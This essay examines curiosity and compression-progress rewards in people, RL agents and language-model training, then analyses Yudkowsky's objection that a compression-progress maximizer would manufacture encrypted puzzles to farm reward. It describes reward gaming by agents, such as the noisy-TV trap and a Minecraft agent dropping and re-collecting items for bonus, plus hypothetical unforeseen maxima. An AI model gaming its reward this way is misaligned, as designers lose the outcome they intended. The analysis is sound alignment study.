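Suppose you correctly guess that a monster likes fries, but are only 60% sure. Encoding that answer takes 0.74 bits. A hundred rounds later you are 95% sure of the same kind of answer, and encoding it takes 0.07 bits. 100 such answers now take about 66 fewer bits, though your score hasn't changed. You can also make progress without any successes. If one of ten keys opens a door and the first nine fail, you know which one works before you open it. In *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning*, Molinaro, Colas and colleagues (2024) call this latent learning progress. Based on an experiment in which 175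 people chose their own goals, they argue that it influences what people decide to work on. If they are right, studies that track only scores may underestimate how much progress matters.

Scores can also rise without any learning. Schmidhuber's formula compares the old and new compressors on the same history, but these experiments compare a person's results on different rounds. If you compare seven tosses of a fair coin with the next eight, luck alone will typically produce a gap of about 20 percentage points in the share of heads. The hedge game has a similar problem because it measures progress as the previous error minus the current one. If a character happens to hide far from its usual spot and then close to it, that counts as progress.

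In a better experiment, researchers would ask people for odds instead of guesses, as Ten and colleagues also suggest. The researchers could regularly return to old examples, ask for new odds, and calculate how many bits each person had saved on the same data. Asking people at each stage how much they were enjoying themselves would make the experiment very close to the test Schmidhuber wanted.

It would still leave out the length of the rules, because nobody knows how many bits a rule takes up in someone's head, and any savings on memories from outside the laboratory. The task would also have to be one that people care about. *Intrinsic motivation in cognitive architecture* (2024) simulates a learner whose curiosity comes from discovering patterns in a maze, but notes that a task this simple might not make real people curious.

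*Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) examines compression more directly than most studies. In six experiments, people had more trouble learning when they had to keep many possible goals in mind, but did better when a simple rule could summarize those goals. So compression helps people learn, but the experiments don't show that people enjoy compressing.

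### One motive among many

The evidence suggests that learning progress has a moderate influence on what people explore, alongside novelty, difficulty and the wish to have a question answered. People's choices give some indirect support to Schmidhuber's first prediction. Support for the second is weaker, since people keep going back to things they have mastered and things they can't learn.

Better experiments might make learning progress look more important, but they couldn't show what a mind with no other motive would do. Everyone in these studies also got tired, wanted to do well, and had other plans for the day. Outside the laboratory, people also have friends and consciences. A biologist who gets bored with frogs may still protect their pond because she likes them or because the neighbors would object to losing it. A compression-progress maximizer that got bored with frogs would have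 no such reasons to protect the pond.

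## What machines rewarded for learning have done

An engineer can build an agent whose only reward is for curiosity, whereas a person always has other motives. Researchers have done this in video games, simulated rooms and a few robots. Many of their agents earn reward for surprise, as Schmidhuber's 1990 machine did, because surprise is easy to measure. Others earn it for improvement, so researchers can check whether they drop a subject once they have mastered it.

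### Agents that earn reward for surprise

Nearly thirty years after that machine, Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried the same kind of reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games (*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, 2018). A neural network predicted a simplified version of the next image from the current one and the agent's action, and the agent's only reward was the network's error. The agent received no points for playing well and no signal that a game had ended.

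Many of the agents learned to play anyway. With one way of simplifying the images, they scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the full wall returns after a loss. A half-broken wall is harder to predict than a full one, so the agent earned more reward by staying alive. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, their rallies got so long that the game software broke down. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works in these games because their designers put new things along the path to winning. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, curiosity worked badly.

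The weakness that Schmidhuber described in 1991 didn't appear in the games, so the team built a maze to test for it. The maze had nine rooms and a single reward in the farthest one. Agents trained only on that reward never found it, while agents that also received curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. Then the team put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal in the end. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. It is the same problem as Schmidhuber's noisy screen, except that the agent can produce more surprise at any time by changing the channel.

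Later that year, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gave the predictor a different task. An untrained network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. The numbers are arbitrary but always the same for a given image, so the second network's error falls as the image becomes familiar. The method, known as RND, adds very little computation.

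The team's main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. RND agents, which also received the game's points, averaged 8,152, compared with 4,753 for an average human player and 2,497 for agents with no curiosity reward. Agents with a bonus for failing to predict the next image averaged only 400 and ended up going back and forth between two rooms. The game randomly repeated some of the player's actions, which created an unintended noisy TV at the edge of each room, where an agent could never tell whether one more step would take it into the next.

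Once RND agents had collected all the points they could get reliably, they often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or darting between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suspect they did this because such dangerous moments are hard to reach and so stay rare in the agent's experience. An agent that earns reward for novelty can therefore spend its time on rare events, even if it has little to learn from them.

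These were landmark results in 2018, but they didn't settle the problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that counting visits to each state reliably avoids noisy TVs in small grid worlds but becomes impractical when there are very many states. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls the problem open. It proposes rewarding learning progress instead, as Schmidhuber did in 1991, and cites the monster game of Ten and colleagues as evidence that people do something similar.

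### Agents that earn reward for improvement

If a robot measures progress by comparing its latest errors with earlier ones, it can earn a reward without learning anything by switching from a toy it predicts badly to a wall it predicts well. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, point out that these false rewards can be larger than the real ones, which would push the robot to keep switching activities. Schmidhuber's formula avoids this by testing the old and new compressors on the same history, while the robot in the 2007 paper sorts its experience into groups of similar situations and measures progress within each group.

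They first tested the method on a simulated robot with two wheels, a loudspeaker and a toy that reacted to sound. Sounds in one range made the toy jump to the robot, which was easy to predict. Sounds in a second range made the toy stand still, so its distance from the robot depended on how the robot moved, which took longer to learn. Sounds in a third range made the toy move at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the easy sounds. Later it switched to the harder ones, and it largely avoided the sounds that made the toy move at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the harder part about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

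They then put a real robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. In a typical run, the robot first moved only its head, then bit in all directions, then swung its leg without looking at anything in particular. After that it learned to bite the first toy, and finally to hit the second. In 200 simulated runs, the robot always went through a period of regular successful biting, and in 78% of runs it also went through a period of successful hitting. The full sequence from looking to skilled biting and hitting, with clumsy attempts before skilled ones, appeared in 34% of runs.

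This is good evidence that a reward for progress can lead an agent from easy subjects to harder ones without a teacher. The robot also returned to one subject, biting, after leaving it. The calculation was simple because the robot only compared average errors and looked one step ahead, but a session with the real robot still took nearly a day.

In *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020) built an agent whose behavior bears more directly on the forecasts about people. It sits in the middle of a simulated room and can only turn to look at the spheres around it. One sphere stays still, another moves back and forth and another moves at random. The rest behave a little like living things. For example, one sphere chases another, or one plays peekaboo by hiding when the agent stares at it.

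The agent learns to predict how the spheres will move. Its reward is the error of an older version of its predictor minus the error of the current version, on the same observations. The older version is a running average of all past ones, so the agent needs to keep only two predictors in memory. An earlier method kept a separate copy for each recent update, and Kim and colleagues found that more than three copies used too much memory. They also compared their agent with three kinds of agent that don't measure progress. The table shows how well each kind predicted by the end, relative to an agent that turned at random (1.0). In the noisy room, three of the four groups of spheres moved at random.

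| What earns reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Lifelike behaviors for which the agent fixated on noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress since an average of past versions | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Progress since the previous version | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Novelty (RND) | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three predictors | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

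The plotted results come from the best five of ten runs, so typical runs probably went less well, but the differences are still large. With each of the three rewards that didn't measure progress, the agent did worse in the noisy room than it did by turning at random. Rewarding progress can fail in a different way, when the old and new predictors are too similar. In the second row, this made the reward so weak that the agent took no particular interest in anything in seven of eight cases.

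The agents with the best progress measure spent much more time watching the lifelike spheres than the other agents. Their attention often rose early and then fell once they could predict what the spheres would do. Kim and colleagues call this "losing interest", which is almost exactly what Schmidhuber expects superintelligences to do with people. But each sphere followed a short fixed program, so the agent could learn nearly everything about it. People learn, change their minds and react to being watched, so an observer may have much more to discover about them. The agent also could not harm the spheres when it lost interest, because it could only look away.

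In *Discovering communication*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2006) had earlier explored a related idea with a robot among objects that communicate and objects that don't. They hypothesized that children discover communication through play because communicating is one of the activities in which they make progress. If so, an agent could become interested in others without sharing any goals with them, contrary to what Schmidhuber suggested about politicians and frogs.

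### Using progress to choose what to practice

In larger environments, researchers have mostly used learning progress to choose which task an agent practices, and given the agent ordinary rewards for completing it. Kanitscheider, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) did this in the video game Minecraft in *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain*. They asked an agent to obtain any of 107 items, from dirt to diamond tools. Many items require obtaining others first. They measured progress as the difference between two running averages of the agent's success rate, one that reacted quickly to changes and one that reacted slowly.

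Success rates alone would have been a poor guide to how much an agent had left to learn. Planks from jungle trees, for example, are only available if the game starts in a jungle. If a fifth of games start there, even an agent that has mastered the task will succeed only 20% of the time. Its success rate will have stopped changing, even though it may look as if the agent has plenty left to learn.

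Kanitscheider and colleagues counted an item as learned if the agent could obtain it at least 5% of the time:

| Training method | Items learned |
| --- | --- |
| Tasks chosen at random | 17 |
| The same, plus a bonus for any item new to the current game | 43 |
| The same, with the bonus only for items not yet learned well | about 70 |
| That bonus, with practice focused on tasks where success is rising | 79 |
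| That bonus, with practice focused on tasks where success is rising or falling | 82 |

The bonuses accounted for most of the improvement, but the team had to block the agent from collecting reward by dropping an item and picking it up again. The bonus in the second row also distracted the agent, which could earn more reward by collecting easy items than by attempting the hard one it had been asked for. Choosing tasks by progress added another 9 to 12 items. Each run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors, so the team shows only one run per method. It presented the work as unfinished.

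With the fourth method, the agent repeatedly forgot and relearned how to work underground. When it got better at collecting saplings, the system gave it more practice at the surface, which improved its other surface skills and led to still more practice there. Meanwhile, its underground skills declined. When they eventually began to improve again, the system detected the improvement and the agent relearned them quickly. The last method prevented this cycle by also giving the agent more practice at any skill that started to decline.

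The system chose the tasks and the agent earned nothing for progress itself, so no agent was cheating here. But if either measure of progress were used as a reward, it would reward an agent for forgetting and relearning forever. Schmidhuber's formula prevents this by subtracting what the agent loses when it forgets.

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a small language model with 248 million parameters. The model played a text game in which it could pick up objects, grow plants and raise animals. Of the game's 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible because something necessary was missing, and only one in a thousand involved raising a carnivore. The most direct way to measure progress would be to test the model repeatedly on every goal, but the researchers found that this took too much computation even for a model this small.

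Instead, the team trained a second version of the language model to predict the agent's chance of reaching each goal. Progress was the size of the difference between its current prediction and that of an older saved copy, whether the chance had risen or fallen. Because the model used the meanings of words, practice with one plant also changed its predictions for others. This method required training the predictor but no extra test games.

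The agent eventually succeeded at least 90% of the time at every kind of achievable goal. No other method did this unless experts had sorted the goals into groups in advance. With those groups, a simpler method learned even faster, because it could quickly set aside all the impossible goals at once. The groups also helped when the agent had mastered the easier goals and wasn't yet making progress on anything else. At that point, past progress can't guide the agent's next choice, so it has to try things at random until something starts to improve.

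### Curiosity in the training of language models

Developers now often train language models to reason by rewarding them only when the final answer is correct. A model that rarely finds a correct answer has little to learn from, so researchers look for ways to make it try a wider range of approaches. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists five strategies for this, including curiosity rewards, branching systematically into alternative lines of reasoning, and starting with easier problems.

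These methods mostly reward surprise. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for writing an answer to which it assigned a low probability. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (2026) notes that CDE also uses disagreement among several networks that estimate how well the model is doing. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards unlikely steps in a chain of reasoning, to stop a model's answers from becoming too alike. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) rewards answers that differ in the model's internal representation, and argues that RND, an alternative, is awkward to use at the scale of language models because it needs extra networks.

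Like the agent with the remote control, a language model controls what surprises it. It writes the text itself, so it could in principle earn a large bonus for gibberish. *CDE* limits this risk by capping the bonus at a fixed fraction of the reward for the task. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the fraction is a fifth, surprise can never add more than 0.2 points. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* adds a penalty so that a few extremely unlikely words can't dominate the bonus.

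Developers use this kind of curiosity as a training aid because it may lead to more correct answers, and they keep the reward for it small so that it doesn't compete with that aim. The mobile agent in *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* is an even clearer example of curiosity serving a task, since it looks up information when it is unsure how to use an unfamiliar app. A compression-progress maximizer would instead solve problems only to learn from them.

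Other researchers use a language model to judge what is worth learning. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss OMNI, a framework based on the idea that language models have picked up people's sense of what is new and worthwhile from the human writing in their training data. They accept that this works in practice but object that what teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, since the two know different things and learn in different ways. A language model also can't inspect itself to find where it could still improve, and it may not recognize a dead end in fields that people haven't explored.

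OMNI bears on the argument between Musk and Alexander because a machine that copied human judgments of what is interesting would be less likely to prefer our fingerprints to our food culture. Musk's plan therefore looks better with something like OMNI than with Schmidhuber's reward. But the machine would be following a copy of our interests, and people also find many terrible things interesting.

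### How close these systems come to the formula

None of these systems receives the reward in Schmidhuber's formula. The table compares the four that measure improvement.

| System | What counts as progress | Tested on the whole history? | Counts the length of the rules? | What progress decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oudeyer and colleagues | Falling prediction error in similar situations | No | No | The next action |
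| Kim and colleagues | An older predictor's error minus the current one's | No, only on sampled observations | No | The agent's reward |
| Kanitscheider and colleagues | A changing success rate | No | No | The next task |
| Gaven and colleagues | A changing predicted success rate | No | No | The next goal |

The agent that watches spheres comes closest to the theory, because it compares two predictors on the same data and earns reward for the difference. But most of its error is measured as distance in the room rather than in bits, and it earns no reward for making the predictor simpler.

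In work from 2026, the fuller version is still a proposal or an ideal. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes an agent that earns reward for improving its predictive compression, minus various penalties. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) uses a mathematical example with two buttons and an idealized learner to study a reward based on the agent's full history.

One reason is that an agent usually has to learn from something before it can tell how much there was to learn. Scoring one task may therefore take a full round of training. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that even then, it's very hard to tell which of the many training examples brought the improvement. Planning ahead is harder still, because the computation needed to find the best sequence of experiments grows exponentially with the number of steps.

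### Why a superintelligence might behave differently

Some of these results should hold however capable the agent is, because they follow from how the reward is defined. A more capable agent rewarded for surprise would be even better at finding or making noise, and an agent rewarded only for improvement would still get nothing from a subject it had completely mastered. The experiments confirm that real learning algorithms often respond to these incentives as the theory predicts.

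It's much less clear what a superintelligence would do next. The agents in these experiments chose from a handful of subjects that researchers had picked to be clearly easy, hard or impossible. The play mat returned to its original state after every action, so the robot couldn't use anything up or permanently break it. Gaven and colleagues advise against applying their findings to open-ended learning in the real world.

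The agents also had very little power over what they observed. They could turn, bite, jump or pick things up, but they couldn't build a telescope, write a program or run an experiment on a person. None of the progress-driven agents sustained their reward by making puzzles for themselves to solve, but they had no means of doing so, so we can't tell from their behavior whether a superintelligence with the same reward would.

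Finally, these agents were shortsighted. In its main experiments, RND discounted curiosity reward by 1% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for less than a twenty-thousandth as much as one received immediately. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must save two keys for the last two doors instead of using them on doors that are easier to find, and the agent rarely managed it. Schmidhuber's formula has no discount, so an agent that followed it and could plan for its whole life might stay with a subject long after it stopped making progress, if it expected a breakthrough later. It might also protect something it found boring because that thing could help it learn in the future.

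## Whether manufactured puzzles would beat science

An agent that plans for its whole life and can build things can make its own patterns instead of waiting for nature to supply them. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this possibility in October 2009 at the Singularity Summit, a conference in New York about the future of AI. During the questions after Schmidhuber's talk on compression progress as the source of science and art, Yudkowsky suggested that an agent seeking compression progress would instead build a device that takes a very regular stream of 1s and 0s, encrypts it so that it looks random, and later reveals the key.

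### Who claimed what

Almost everything on record about this exchange comes from Yudkowsky. According to *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry he mostly wrote for Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, Schmidhuber proposed compression gain as the best and most moral goal for an AI. Yudkowsky (2016) retold the story in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford, this time to tease people who think they have found the only goal an AI needs. Neither version includes a reply from Schmidhuber.

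Two people who wrote about the talk at the time don't mention a moral claim. The live report in The New Atlantis covers saved bits, music, and jokes, but it stops before the questions. Khan, in *Singularity Summit 2009*, calls the talk probably his favorite of the conference and doesn't mention the exchange. Both accounts are short and could easily have left the claim out. But Schmidhuber also makes no such claim in the paper he had revised that April. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems that come from outside, and he explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could do harm.

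So Yudkowsky may have remembered the claim as stronger than it was. That matters much more for judging Schmidhuber than for judging the formula, because you can still ask what would earn the most reward for an agent that has only this goal.

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, credits Steve Rayhawk with another version of this objection. It uses a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random to anyone who doesn't have the seed. The agent first observes the sequence and then looks up the seed, which lets it replace its long description of the sequence with a short one. This is nearly the same device as Yudkowsky's, because a common way to encrypt a message is to combine it with such a sequence, and if the message is all zeros, the result is the sequence itself. Looks thanks Schmidhuber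 for discussing the paper, so Schmidhuber presumably knew of the objection by 2010.

### Why the sum favors puzzles

The reward at each step is the number of bits that the agent's latest learning saves on its whole history. To see what this adds up to over a lifetime, write D(t) for the number of bits the agent needs at step t to store everything it has seen so far. Write A(t+1) for what the next observation adds when it arrives, before the agent has learned anything from it. Then

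r_int(t+1) = D(t) + A(t+1) − D(t+1)

The first two terms are what the old compressor needs for the longer history, and the last is what the new compressor needs. If you add up these rewards from the first step to the last step T, every D in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels:

total reward = D(1) + [A(2) + A(3) + … + A(T)] − D(T)

The agent can't change where it started, so it can raise its total only by observing data that take many bits to encode on arrival and by having a short description of all the data at the end. The ideal data therefore look completely random at first and turn out to be completely simple. The total doesn't depend on how the agent found the short description, or on whether it learned anything deep along the way.

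Suppose the agent has a camera that delivers a million bits per second. If it points the camera at Yudkowsky's device for an hour, it receives 3.6 billion bits. With good encryption, no practical method predicts the next bit better than a coin toss, so each bit takes up a full bit of storage. Then the device shows the agent a 256-bit key. The agent also needs a decryption program, which might take 10,000 bits. It can now replace 3,600,000,000 bits with 10,256, so it earns a reward of 3,599,989,744. In the next hour the device switches to a new key. The agent already has the program, so it only has to add 256 bits.

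Here is how that compares with an hour of watching something in nature. The numbers for the forest are made up.

| One hour in front of the camera | Bits on arrival | Bits at the end | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 3.6 billion | 3.6 billion | 0 |
| A forest, when the agent discovers a new regularity | 400 million | 360 million | 40 million |
| The same forest, once the agent knows the regularity | 360 million | 360 million | 0 |
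| Encrypted zeros with a new key | 3.6 billion | 256 | almost 3.6 billion |

The device would still win if the forest numbers were very different. The agent can always store an observation in raw form, so an hour of video takes up at most 3.6 billion bits when it arrives, and compressing it later can't save more than that. The device comes within 256 bits of this limit. A forest can't come that close, because the agent can already predict much of what it sees there, and some of the rest is noise it can never compress.

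Science also reduces its own future rewards, because new data that obey a known law can be compressed little further. Solving one of the device's puzzles does not help compress the next, so its rewards do not shrink in this way.

A scientific discovery has the advantage that it can shorten everything the agent has already stored. If the agent had recorded the forest for a year at 400 million bits per hour before finding the regularity, the discovery would save about 350 billion bits at once. But the device would save as many in about four days. Decrypting an hour of data would also take an ordinary computer only seconds, while a discovery might take years of work.

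The agent might still be an excellent scientist for quite a while. It could keep its camera on the device and use spare computing time to look for patterns in its old records, since those still count. It would also need physics and engineering to build the device, add more cameras and keep itself running for longer, all of which raise the total. But most of its science would be a way to get more puzzles, and once its equipment was as good as it could make it, the agent would have little reason to look at anything else.

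The agent really would save all those bits, which is what its designer asked for, so it wouldn't be cheating in the usual sense of breaking into its reward counter and typing in a large number.

### What if it could find the key itself?

Looks points out that the objection depends on how the agent counts running time. If the agent ignores running time, seeing the seed doesn't shorten its description of the sequence, because the sequence already had a short one. A small program could try every possible seed until one reproduced the beginning of the sequence, and then print the rest.

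Schmidhuber's other measure counts running time, but only logarithmically, so doubling the time adds one bit. Looks considers a sequence of 2^n bits made from a seed of n bits. Printing the sequence takes about 2^n steps even if the agent already has the seed, and searching for the seed takes about n times as long. That factor of n adds only log n bits, so seeing the seed would save very little.

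A similar calculation applies to the hour of encrypted zeros. Trying every 256-bit key takes up to 2^256 attempts, but on a logarithmic scale this adds only 256 bits. In theory, then, the whole hour can be described in a few hundred bits plus a short program, even before the device reveals anything.

However, the agent can't use that description. In Schmidhuber's design, the agent tests a compressor by running it on the history. Trying a billion billion keys per second, this one would take more than 10^51 years to finish. The agent's actual compressor will keep storing the stream bit by bit until the key arrives, so the reward stays at 3.6 billion.

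A designer could change the rule to give the agent credit for any program it can prove correct, even if it can't run the program. Because the agent built the device, it could prove that a search for the key would succeed, so the puzzle would lose nearly all its value. But a lot of worthwhile learning would also lose nearly all its value. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can write a short program that plays perfectly by checking every possible game, so an agent that knew those rules would get almost no credit for learning to play well.

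### Forgetting on purpose

The agent can't replace a device by forgetting what it knows and learning it again, because the formula subtracts reward for forgetting. If the agent deletes the key to the first hour, it loses 3.6 billion bits of reward, and it only gets them back when it looks the key up again.

This protection disappears if the designer doesn't penalize losses, which is an easy mistake to make. In his informal outline, Schmidhuber describes a reward whenever the compressor saves bits but doesn't say what happens when it gets worse. His general definition also lets the designer choose how to compare the compressor's old and new performance, and he recommends simple subtraction only as the most obvious choice. A designer who wanted to encourage a clumsy learner might well reward its gains and ignore its setbacks.

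That agent could then earn 3.6 billion every time it deleted the key and read it again. It might do this every few seconds, compared with once an hour for new puzzles, and it would never need another observation. Only the time it had left would now limit its total reward.

### Would it get bored?

Schmidhuber's account of boredom doesn't support the most natural reply to Yudkowsky, which is that a curious agent would soon tire of such a game. Schmidhuber says that his agent gets bored with things it can already compress, and with things that will apparently stay incompressible. An encrypted stream with a new key is neither, because the agent can't compress it on arrival but expects from experience that it will soon compress it to almost nothing. In the 2026 version of the theory, data are interesting if the agent expects to shorten them, so the stream would be about as interesting as anything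 could be.

Schmidhuber's red boxes, each holding a new pattern that is easy to learn, are a harmless version of this. The device gives the agent an endless supply of them.

A person would get bored because the puzzles would all seem the same after a few rounds. They would know that the next hour will look random until a key explains it, and they wouldn't care about the individual bits. The agent knows this too, but the formula counts only bits, and this knowledge doesn't help the agent predict any of them.

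People enjoy some manufactured puzzles, such as detective novels, where the culprit's name explains many details that didn't seem to fit together. But nobody reads pages of encrypted text for the pleasure of getting the key. Looks concludes that people don't value all compression equally and care first about data that matter to them, such as faces and relationships. This is a problem for the theory as an explanation of human curiosity as well as a goal for machines.

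### Would a real agent find the trick?

Real learning systems rarely find the best possible strategy. An agent that learns by trial and error would have to build the device, watch apparent noise for an hour without any reward, and then connect the reward at the end with its decision to build it. None of the agents in experiments so far could have done that.

This reply works for today's curious robots, but it gets weaker as agents get better at planning. Yudkowsky thought of the trick during a conference, so a superintelligence could presumably think of it too. The agent also only needs a puzzle that gives more reward than its next experiment would, not the best possible one. Simple learners already find small tricks like this. Kanitscheider and colleagues had to stop their Minecraft agent from dropping an item and picking it up again to collect its bonus.

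The reply is also awkward for Schmidhuber because he defines optimal curiosity as whatever maximizes the expected lifetime sum. One of the ideal agents he proposes is his self-rewriting Gödel machine, which he says can't get stuck on a strategy that is merely better than similar ones. If it could prove that building the device was better than doing science, it would build the device.

### Would other rewards keep it in line?

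Schmidhuber proposed curiosity as an aid for agents that also have other goals. An agent that earns external reward for useful work has a reason to do that work instead of making puzzles.

The strength of that reason depends on how the designer weighs curiosity reward against reward for the work. If the designer simply adds the two, the device yields a million units per second, and the work would have to yield more than that. The designer could instead cap curiosity reward at perhaps 1,000 bits a day. This would make the device much less dangerous, since a bigger one would yield nothing extra. But the agent could then reach its daily limit with a thousandth of a second of encrypted zeros. It would have no further reason to be curious until the next day, so the drive would no longer serve its purpose.

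A strict cap therefore protects the agent's other work. What the agent does with the rest of its time depends on the external reward, so that reward must itself be good.

### Could a better measure exclude puzzles?

The key to one hour of encrypted zeros helps the agent compress only that hour of data, whereas the law of gravity helps it compress observations of falling apples, tides and planets. This suggests rewarding the agent only for regularities that also help it compress other data.

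Schaul, Pape and colleagues, in *Coherence Progress*, come close to this idea, although they weren't trying to answer Yudkowsky. Schmidhuber was one of them. They start from how much two sets of data help to compress each other:

s(a, b) = l(a) + l(b) − l(a and b together)

Here l is the compressed length. Two articles about big cats share many words and phrases, so they take fewer bits compressed together than separately. The coherence of a history is the average of s over many ways of splitting it in two, and a new observation is interesting if it raises that average. Repetition gets boring fast. If the agent keeps seeing the same incompressible string, each new copy is worth half as much as the one before.

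They tried it on Wikipedia articles, using a compressor that doesn't learn. Starting from the article on humans, they repeatedly added whichever animal article would raise coherence the most. The first was the chimpanzee, followed by the hippopotamus, the jaguar and the leopard. The options also included an empty article, a scrambled one and repeats of articles already added, but none of these ever raised coherence the most.

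Whether this measure would exclude the device depends on the compressor. An ordinary file compressor can't decrypt anything, so the key and the stream count as unrelated and the puzzle is worthless. A compressor with unlimited computing time would find the key and store the stream in a few hundred bits from the start, so the puzzle would again be worth very little. But a compressor that can use a key without being able to guess it needs 3.6 billion bits for the stream alone and only a few hundred for the stream and the key together, so the two count as about as closely related as any data could be. The trick therefore works on an agent that is clever but has limited computing time, as any superintelligence that anyone could build would be.

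A stricter rule could require a regularity to help with data from a separate source, which would exclude the basic device. But the agent could then have two devices use the same key, and the designer would have to define what makes two sources separate. If the rule excluded all data that the agent had caused, it would exclude experiments too, since scientists also create the data they explain.

Looks suggests the simpler fix of weighting progress by what the data are about. Sequences from a random generator would count for nothing, while books and pictures of human faces would count for something. He admits that this makes the principle less elegant. The weighting would stop the agent from watching encrypted zeros, but a program can also turn a 256-bit seed into millions of pictures of people who don't exist. Each face would look new when it arrived, and the seed would later explain them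 all. To exclude these pictures too, the weights would have to encode which faces matter and why. The weights would then determine most of what the agent chose to do, with compression progress contributing very little.

### Agents that want to know which world they are in

Laurent Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter defined curiosity without counting saved bits in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013). Their knowledge-seeking agent starts with a list of possible worlds, each a complete set of rules for what the agent would observe after each action, and gives each world a probability. Its reward is how much its observations change those probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler distance. They proved that this agent doesn't mistake noise for information, and that it learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

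The size of the data makes no difference to this agent. If it begins with 1,000 equally likely worlds, it has about 10 bits of uncertainty, and it can expect to earn at most 10 bits in its whole life, even if it watches a camera for a century. (With infinitely many possible worlds, the initial uncertainty can be infinite, and then there may be no such limit.)

Yudkowsky's trick largely fails here. If the device picks its key at random, seeing the key is like seeing the results of 256 coin tosses, which reveals almost nothing about the rules of the world. If the key is a fixed part of the world, learning it can be worth up to 256 bits. The agent earns nowhere near 3.6 billion in either case. It also has unlimited computing time in theory, so it could work out the key from the first few hundred bits of the stream.

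Nobody can build that agent, and the trick could still work on a practical version of it. For example, an agent might keep a separate prediction for each upcoming bit and add up how much each prediction changes. If the device reveals the key just before the stream begins, 3.6 billion predictions go from 50% to near certainty. The agent earns a bit for each one, which counts the key's 256 bits of information millions of times over.

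The ideal agent's definition of curiosity keeps it from manufacturing information, but not from collecting facts that people consider trivial. It values 256 bits about a key that was always there exactly as much as 256 bits about the laws of physics. If its possible worlds differ in where each grain of sand lies, it has a reason to look at the sand.

### Imagining the maximum of a simple goal

Yudkowsky uses the 2009 exchange as his main example of what he calls an unforeseen maximum. A programmer wants an outcome that is good by some standard V, which may be too complicated to write down, and gives the AI a simpler goal U. Among the options the programmer can think of, the one that scores highest on U, call it π₁, is also good by V. But the AI can choose from a larger set, which includes an option π₀ with

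E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]

where E[U | π] is the expected score on U if the AI chooses π. If π₀ is much worse by V, the programmer has made a mistake. In this case U is compression progress, π₁ is doing science and art, and π₀ is building the device.

π₀ is easy to miss. When you ask how to compress your observations, you think of things you would like to do anyway, and watching encrypted zeros isn't one of them. Testing might not reveal the problem either. Arbital notes that an AI may have fewer options during development than later, so it could behave well for years simply because it can't yet build the device.

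Goals with an obvious stopping point can have the same problem. *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of a 2016 talk from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky works, describes a robot that gets a score of 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The robot can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full, so it can always raise its expected score a little by pouring in more water, and a very powerful robot might never stop.

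The computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Yudkowsky quotes, explains why such solutions can do so much damage. A system pursuing a goal that depends on only some features of the world will often push the other features to extremes. Compression progress depends on the data the agent has stored and how briefly the agent can describe it. It depends on what happens to the forest, or to anyone living there, only where that affects the data.

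Yudkowsky draws from this the much broader conclusion that no simple goal would do. Arbital's *Complexity of value* cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things people seem to value for their own sake. It includes knowledge, beauty and novelty, which Schmidhuber's theory at least tries to cover, but also friendship, freedom, and a fair distribution of good and bad things. The entry argues that you can't reduce such a list to one short rule, and gives Schmidhuber's theory as an example of a failed attempt. It adds that leaving out one item could ruin everything, for example if an AI understood all that makes a life go well except that somebody has to be conscious to enjoy it.

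Part of the argument is that most long strings have no short description. Only about one in 10^24 of all possible 1,000-byte files could be shortened by even 10 bytes, so if a full account of human values takes 1,000 bytes, a one-line version is unlikely to exist. This is weaker than it sounds, because human values aren't a string picked at random. A physicist in 1600 could have argued in the same way that no short rule would cover both falling apples and the planets. Arbital concedes that it has no general proof that every simple proposal must fail.

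The device itself is much better evidence against Schmidhuber's formula. Even without a theory of human values, we can see that watching encrypted zeros is a poor substitute for science, yet the calculation shows that the formula rewards it far more. This is evidence about only one goal, so rejecting a different simple goal would require a separate argument about what would maximize it.

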